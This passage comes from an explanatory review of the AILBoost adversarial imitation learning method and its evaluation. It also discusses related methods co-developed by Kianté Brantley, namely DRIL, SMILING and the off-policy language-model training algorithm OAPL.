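Unequal tuning may explain part of the reversal. Chang and colleagues ran the original code for IQ-Learn and ValueDICE with the settings reported for MuJoCo, and also tried the settings for one task on another. For AILBoost, they searched over five values each for the mixing weight, the number of discriminator updates and the number of policy steps, and two values for a fourth setting, which would make 250 combinations in a full search. Humanoid Stand also has many more joints to control than the three tasks in the table.

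Later work makes it less likely that IQ-Learn's difficulties were an accident of one test. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed and notes that AIL methods often do as well or better. Still, a complete failure on one task is weak evidence about IQ-Learn in general when nobody has tuned it for that task as thoroughly as its rival.

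### Learning from images

Chang and colleagues also tested whether AILBoost works when the learner sees only images. Each state was a stack of three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels. They replaced SAC with DrQ-v2, an algorithm from *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* that learns from pixels using data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). They gave the learners ten demonstrations and compared AILBoost only with DAC and BC.

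With image observations, AILBoost did as well as DAC or better on Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, the only two tasks tested. The experts were weaker than before, scoring 823.1 and 806.3, so they were easier to match. Chang and colleagues reasonably conclude that boosting preserves DAC's ability to scale to images. But the test contains one easy and one medium task, and AILBoost's lead with state observations was largest on the hard task. DrQ-v2 can learn humanoid locomotion from pixels, so a harder image task was possible, though it probably would have taken a lot of compute.

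### How much training does each round need?

Because neural networks only approximate the exact solutions that the theory assumes, Chang and colleagues varied how long the discriminator and the policy trained. With five demonstrations and three seeds, they compared four schedules:

- 1,000 policy updates for every 100 discriminator updates, as in the main experiments
- 1,000 policy updates for every 10 discriminator updates
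- 1,000 policy updates for every discriminator update
- 100 policy updates for every 100 discriminator updates

More policy updates per discriminator update made learning much slower, although AILBoost eventually reached the expert's level. Too few discriminator updates generally hurt performance. This makes sense because a poorly trained discriminator estimates the log ratio poorly, so further policy training only fits the policy more closely to the wrong reward.

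Chang and colleagues conclude that AILBoost is robust to the schedule as long as both networks get enough updates. An appendix adds two schedules with even fewer policy updates and extends the test to four tasks. These tasks do not include Humanoid Stand, where AILBoost stood out most, so the test does not show how much the schedule matters there.

The published settings also leave the total amount of training unclear. They list 100 policies with 1,000 state-action pairs each, or 100,000 pairs in total, but the axis of the appendix's learning curves runs to 1.4 million samples. Each action lasts two simulator frames, so counting frames instead of pairs would raise the total only to 200,000. The same list gives DAC "10e6" steps, which is ten million as written.

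AILBoost may have trained for many more than 100 rounds. This would hardly change the final ensemble, because the newest 59 policies hold 95% of the weight either way, but a full run could require up to 14 times as much training. The code could settle the number of rounds, but Chang's research page links to code for two other papers and not for AILBoost. The conference proceedings list a supplementary file.

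Chang and colleagues report that AILBoost needed fewer samples than DAC. This comparison slightly favours DAC, because they score AILBoost's whole ensemble rather than its newest policy. With a mixing weight of 0.05, the policy AILBoost draws for an episode is about 19 rounds old on average. If the policies improve steadily, the newest one should score higher than the ensemble.

### Did the weights cause the gain?

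AILBoost differs from DAC in more than how it weights replay buffer data, although Chang and colleagues present their results as evidence for "properly weighting" that data. AILBoost also trains the discriminator with a different objective and returns an ensemble instead of the latest policy. The two methods also had different ratios of discriminator to policy updates, which Chang and colleagues call one of the core differences between them. Their schedule test shows that this ratio can have a large effect.

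The evaluation does not include a version of AILBoost with equal weights and everything else unchanged. If that version scored the same, AILBoost's performance would be due to the ensemble, the objective or the schedule, not the weighting. This is quite possible, because Chen and colleagues proved that some forms of unweighted reuse converge.

Chang and colleagues came close to running this test when they chose the mixing weight $\alpha$ from 0.95, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. At 0.95, the discriminator learns almost entirely from the newest policy, much as in GAIL, while at 0.05 it also learns from dozens of earlier ones. They chose 0.05, the value closest to DAC's equal weighting, for both the state-based and image-based tests. This suggests that keeping old data mattered more than discounting it, but they did not publish the scores for the other four values.

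Small design choices in AIL can also produce gains that look like the effect of a larger idea, which is another reason for caution. Chirra and colleagues studied the formula that turns the discriminator's estimate into a reward, and found that changing only this formula could improve the final policy. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's. One common formula uses $\ell$ itself as the reward, and another uses $\ln(1+e^{\ell})$. For a pair with $\ell=-2$, which the learner visits too often, the first gives a penalty of 2 and the second gives a small reward of 0.13.

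This problem affects the whole field. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues) observed that researchers rarely test AIL's design choices together, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2024) adds that datasets, reinforcement-learning algorithms and evaluation settings vary between papers. Chang and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by using the same expert data for every method and their own implementations of DAC and AILBoost, with mostly shared settings. Their comparison with DAC is therefore more informative than one based on scores from separate papers.

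AILBoost's large lead over ValueDICE can't come from its unbiased estimates in random environments, because all five tasks are deterministic.

Deterministic tasks may also make learning from one demonstration easier. Li and colleagues derive data requirements for a related AIL method that learns a model of its environment. These requirements grow in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ in deterministic systems and $1/\epsilon^2$ in random ones, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten times as much data in a deterministic system and a hundred times as much in a random one.

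### AIL benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still used the DeepMind Control Suite in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, running eight of its tasks with three seeds each. They compared their method, CoPT-AIL, with FILTER, PPIL and HyPE, which they call the previous state of the art, and with BC, IQ-Learn and OLLIE. They didn't include DAC or AILBoost, so the comparison doesn't show whether AILBoost would still be competitive.

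CoPT-AIL reduces practice by a different route from AILBoost. AIL can start from a cloned policy, but this usually helps little, because the reward is still random at first and quickly spoils the policy. Xu and colleagues therefore use the cloned policy to initialise the reward as well, setting it to $\log \pi^{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)$. The formulas behind IQ-Learn explain why this works. With the expert's policy in place of the clone, and without discounting, they give

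$$\log\pi^e(a\mid s) = r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

The two $V$ terms cancel from one step to the next, so the log probability ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier methods on all eight tasks. When Xu and colleagues removed the reward initialisation but kept the cloned policy, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining. AILBoost's weights still need this kind of test.

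Faster simulators have also let researchers run more seeds. Chirra and colleagues used 16 seeds per result on Brax, which runs MuJoCo-style tasks on graphics processors, and on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. They had a language model write new reward formulas by combining existing ones, trained a policy with each, and kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert. The best formula outperformed GAIL and three other AIL methods on tasks not used in the search. The learners had ten demonstrations, but on the MuJoCo tasks each contained only every 20th step of a 1,000-step episode. The ten together therefore held 500 pairs, as many as one of AILBoost's demonstrations.

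Chirra and colleagues mainly trained with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. They note that simulation can run up to 1,000 times faster on graphics processors than on ordinary processors. At that speed, discarded data can be replaced quickly, so AILBoost's efficient reuse of old data matters most for physical robots and slow simulators.

In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested a method called SAILOR on a dozen tasks from three benchmarks, in which robots manipulate objects using camera images. SAILOR consistently beat diffusion policies, a strong form of BC, trained on the same demonstrations. Giving BC five to ten times as many demonstrations did not close the gap. AILBoost's image-based experiments cover only walking and running, not manipulation.

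## How does AILBoost fit into Kianté Brantley's work on imitation learning?

Kianté Brantley is the fourth of AILBoost's five authors; Jonathan Chang is the first and Wen Sun the last. Brantley was then a postdoctoral associate at Cornell, working with Thorsten Joachims, after a doctorate at the University of Maryland under Hal Daumé III. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard and an investigator at its Kempner Institute, according to the institute's *Kianté Brantley* profile.

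AILBoost came between two other imitation methods that Brantley helped develop, DRIL in 2020 and SMILING in late 2024. Sun is an author of all three. Sun is also an author of 13 of the 31 works on Brantley's *Publications* page, which runs to 2025, so this line of research is as much Sun's as Brantley's.

All three methods try to stop a learner from drifting away from the expert's behaviour when the expert is no longer available. In the slides for his talk *Expert in the Loop*, Brantley's research question is how to do this without "an online queryable expert", which DAgger needs.

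### DRIL: rewarding the learner where clones agree

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, start from the fact that policies cloned from the same demonstrations usually agree in states the expert visited often. Elsewhere the data does not settle what to do, so the clones tend to differ. DRIL turns this difference into a reward:

1. Make several versions of the expert's dataset by drawing pairs from it at random with replacement, so that each version repeats some pairs and omits others. Train one clone on each version with BC.
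2. For any state and action, calculate the variance of the probabilities that the $E$ clones give to that action:

$$C(s,a) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(\pi_i(a\mid s)-\bar\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

3. Choose a threshold near the top of the range that this variance takes on the expert's own data. The reward is +1 up to the threshold and −1 above it.
4. Train a separate policy, alternating one BC update on the demonstrations with one reinforcement-learning update on the reward.

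Suppose five clones assign probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 to steering left on a familiar stretch of road. The variance is 0.0002. If they assign 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on the grass beside the road, the variance is 0.1, which is 500 times as large. The learner loses reward on the grass, so it learns to get back to the road.

The BC updates in step 4 are necessary because agreement among the clones does not by itself identify the right action. If the demonstrator takes a wrong turn 10% of the time in some state, clones with enough data will all learn to take it about 10% of the time. Because they agree about both turns, a learner that always took the wrong one would lose no reward.

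Brantley and colleagues prove that DRIL's extra loss over $T$ steps is at most $3u\kappa\epsilon T$, where $\epsilon$ is the optimisation error and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add. The constant $\kappa$ is small if the expert's data covers some region of states well and the clones disagree strongly everywhere outside it. On a three-state problem where BC reaches its worst case of $T^2\epsilon$, they calculate that $\kappa$ is at most about 12. Since $u$ is 1 there, DRIL's bound is $36\epsilon T$, which is better than BC's for episodes longer than 36 steps. They left the size of $\kappa$ in more realistic problems to future work.

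In experiments, DRIL helped most on Atari games. Brantley and colleagues tested six games with between one and 20 demonstrations. DRIL beat BC in most cases, often by a wide margin, while GAIL never reached a meaningful score despite a search over its settings. On six continuous control tasks, DRIL clearly improved on BC only on Walker2D. BC matched the expert on several tasks with as few as three demonstrations. GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on two of the six tasks and worse on two others.

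### A fixed gauge or the imitator itself

DRIL and AILBoost both train an ensemble of policies but use it differently. DRIL uses its clones only to measure how unfamiliar a state is, not to act in the environment, and returns a separate policy trained with that measure. AILBoost's ensemble is itself the imitator, and its members are useful because their differences can cancel out when averaged. Chang and colleagues do not cite DRIL, so the shared use of ensembles is not evidence that one method developed from the other.

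DRIL's clones do not change once practice begins, so the reward stays fixed. This makes the reinforcement learning simpler than in AIL, where the reward changes with each update to the discriminator, but DRIL cannot correct a bad reward. If the learner finds states where the clones happen to agree even though the expert never went there, it keeps receiving +1. A discriminator would train on data from those states and start to penalise them.

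Petrazzini and Antonelo ran into this problem in a follow-up from September 2026, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*. They first checked their implementation on the Atari game Breakout, where BC scored 5 and DRIL scored 355 with one demonstration. They then moved to CarRacing, where the learner sees a track from above and controls steering and a combined throttle and brake. Brantley and colleagues had not tested DRIL on a task with both image inputs and continuous actions.

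Petrazzini and Antonelo used two experts. One drew its actions from a Gaussian distribution and clipped those outside the allowed range, and the other used a Beta distribution, which never leaves the range. They also tried both distributions for the learner. The table gives average scores over 100 new tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task:

| Expert's actions | Demonstrations | Best BC | Best DRIL checkpoint | Change | Same DRIL learner at the end of training |
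|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 1 | 216 | 348 | +61% | 143 |
| Clipped | 20 | 758 | 802 | +6% | 218 |
| Bounded | 1 | 161 | 341 | +112% | 184 |
| Bounded | 20 | 794 | 738 | −7% | 267 |

The gains with one demonstration are large, but Petrazzini and Antonelo picked the best checkpoint using the true task score, which an imitation learner normally doesn't have. By the end of training, three of the four DRIL learners were worse than BC, two of them by more than 500 points. The differences with 20 demonstrations are small compared with the variation between tracks (about 1.5 standard errors), and each setting had only one training run, so they could easily be noise.

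The learners with Beta distributions received a reward of +1 almost all the time, even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. The reward therefore gave reinforcement learning little information, and its updates moved the policy away from a good clone. The formula for disagreement may be partly responsible. For continuous actions, Petrazzini and Antonelo calculate it as $a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a$, where $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance of the clones' suggested actions. The result shrinks as the learner's action $a$ gets smaller. If the learner neither steers nor uses the pedals, $a=0$ and it gets +1 in every state, however much the clones disagree. Larger ensembles and changes to the reward did not stop the decline.

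### SMILING: replacing the discriminator with regression

AILBoost changes the discriminator's training data but still needs a discriminator. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the discriminator with two diffusion models. Brantley and Sun are the last two of the paper's five authors. Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to examples and teaching a network to predict the noise. This amounts to learning the score function, which gives the direction in which the data becomes more probable. The network predicts the noise well on examples like those it trained on and badly on others.

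Their method, SMILING, works as follows:

1. Train a network $g^e$ on the expert's states, once.
2. In each round $k$, train a second network $g_k$ on the states visited by all the learner's earlier policies, with equal weights.
3. Give each state a cost equal to the expert network's squared error minus the learner network's:

$$c_k(s) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\lVert g^e(s_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert g_k(s_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2\Big]$$

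4. Train the next policy to minimise this cost with reinforcement learning.

Here $s_t$ is the state after adding noise $\epsilon$ at noise level $t$. The cost is high where the expert's network predicts badly and the learner's network predicts well, which means the state is common in the learner's history and rare in the expert's. AILBoost's log ratio plays the same role.

Wu and colleagues present SMILING as an alternative to adversarial training, which they call unstable, but like adversarial methods, SMILING is a game in which the policy minimises a quantity that $g_k$ maximises. It differs in how it trains $g_k$, which learns by ordinary regression to predict noise that the program itself added. $g_k$ can also be a simpler function than a discriminator. If states follow a Gaussian distribution, the score is linear in the state, while the best discriminator between two such distributions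 is not. On Cheetah Run, DAC learned faster than SMILING with ordinary networks. When Wu and colleagues made both methods' networks purely linear, DAC became slower and much less consistent, and SMILING overtook it.

Like AILBoost, SMILING compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. Its convergence theorem covers an equally weighted ensemble of all $K$ policies, for which DAC's unweighted buffer would have been correct. But Wu and colleagues credit DAgger, not AILBoost, for the idea of pooling old data. They cite AILBoost among several works that propose losses for training discriminators, and again as a way to stabilise adversarial training through boosting. They say their method could be added on top of such stabilising techniques.

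The theorem also improves on earlier guarantees for how much expert data the learner needs. With $N$ expert samples, the error usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. SMILING's error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ if either the expert's or the learner's total cost varies little between episodes. Four times as much data then cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. The result assumes that the networks can represent the score function of every policy.

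### Learning from states alone

SMILING can learn without seeing the expert's actions, which matters when the only record is something like a video, which shows where a body moved but not the torque on each joint. Chang and colleagues had named discrete control and imitation from observations alone as future work for AILBoost. SMILING addresses the latter with a different method, and Wu and colleagues do not present it as a continuation of AILBoost. Sun had co-written a paper on imitation from observations alone in 2019.

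Wu and colleagues tested SMILING on three tasks from HumanoidBench, a difficult simulated-humanoid benchmark: sitting down, crawling through a tunnel and walking through a dense field of poles. The experts averaged 794, 914 and 879 on these tasks, respectively. For each task, the learners had five recorded episodes of 1,000 states each. After 3 million training steps, SMILING came close to the expert at crawling and got through the poles, though less steadily than the expert. DAC also learned from states alone, but its performance collapsed on both tasks. BC scored well below SMILING on both, even though it had the expert's actions.

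The experts had trained on the true reward for 5.4 million steps at crawling and 16 million at the poles. SMILING used far fewer steps, although Wu and colleagues trained the experts until their scores stopped improving, which may have taken longer than necessary.

SMILING also needed fewer demonstrations than DAC. On Humanoid Walk, a DeepMind Control Suite task, it approached the expert's level with 5,000 expert states, while DAC needed 25,000. Both methods used networks of the same size, and the results are averages over five runs. Two of the tasks, Ball in Cup Catch and Cheetah Run, also appear in the AILBoost paper, but Wu and colleagues did not test AILBoost, so their results don't establish whether SMILING is better than AILBoost.

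### Language models

Brantley worked on language before AILBoost, with publications including a 2017 paper at a machine translation conference and a 2019 paper on text generation. Imitation learning applies naturally to language, because the text so far can serve as the state and the next word as the action. A model trained on human text can drift when it continues its own text, and Brantley's slides treat this "exposure bias" as the same problem as the drift of a cloned policy. In 2020, Brantley and colleagues suggested that DRIL's disagreement cost could help fine-tune language or translation models whose output becomes less coherent as it goes on.

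In 2023, the year before AILBoost appeared at ICLR, Chang, Brantley and Sun published a paper with two colleagues at a workshop on instruction tuning, which trains language models to follow instructions. Their work on language models therefore ran alongside AILBoost rather than starting as an application of it.

Brantley's stated aims now centre on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models. According to his Kempner Institute profile, he works on the "misalignment issues that machine learning systems based on foundation models often encounter". He does this by studying algorithms that learn from interactive feedback. The AILBoost paper makes no claim about AI safety, and its experiments measure only how well simulated bodies perform their tasks.

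AILBoost's central difficulty, learning from data that an older policy produced, also arises in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, which Brantley co-wrote. In it, Ritter, Oertell and Guo (2026) point out that reinforcement learning for language models often uses on-policy algorithms on data that is not on-policy. Large training systems generate answers on some machines and update the model on others, so the copy that generates the answers lags behind the one being trained. The software that generates text can also give slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

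Two common remedies are importance weighting, the correction that Kostrikov and colleagues left out of DAC because it was too noisy, and modifying the software that generates text. Ritter and colleagues avoid both with OAPL, a training algorithm designed for data from a lagging copy. OAPL beat GRPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, on competition mathematics even when GRPO had importance weighting. It matched the coding model DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with a third as many generated answers during training. OAPL still worked when the copy was more than 400 updates behind, which Ritter and colleagues describe as 100 times further off-policy than earlier approaches.

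AILBoost and OAPL both use old data without estimating importance weights. AILBoost does this by returning a mixture of its old policies, so that the stored data matches the policy it evaluates, while OAPL changes the learning algorithm. OAPL is also designed for reinforcement learning, where a reward is available, rather than for imitating an expert. Ritter and colleagues introduce it as a response to the way language-model training systems work and do not trace it to AILBoost.
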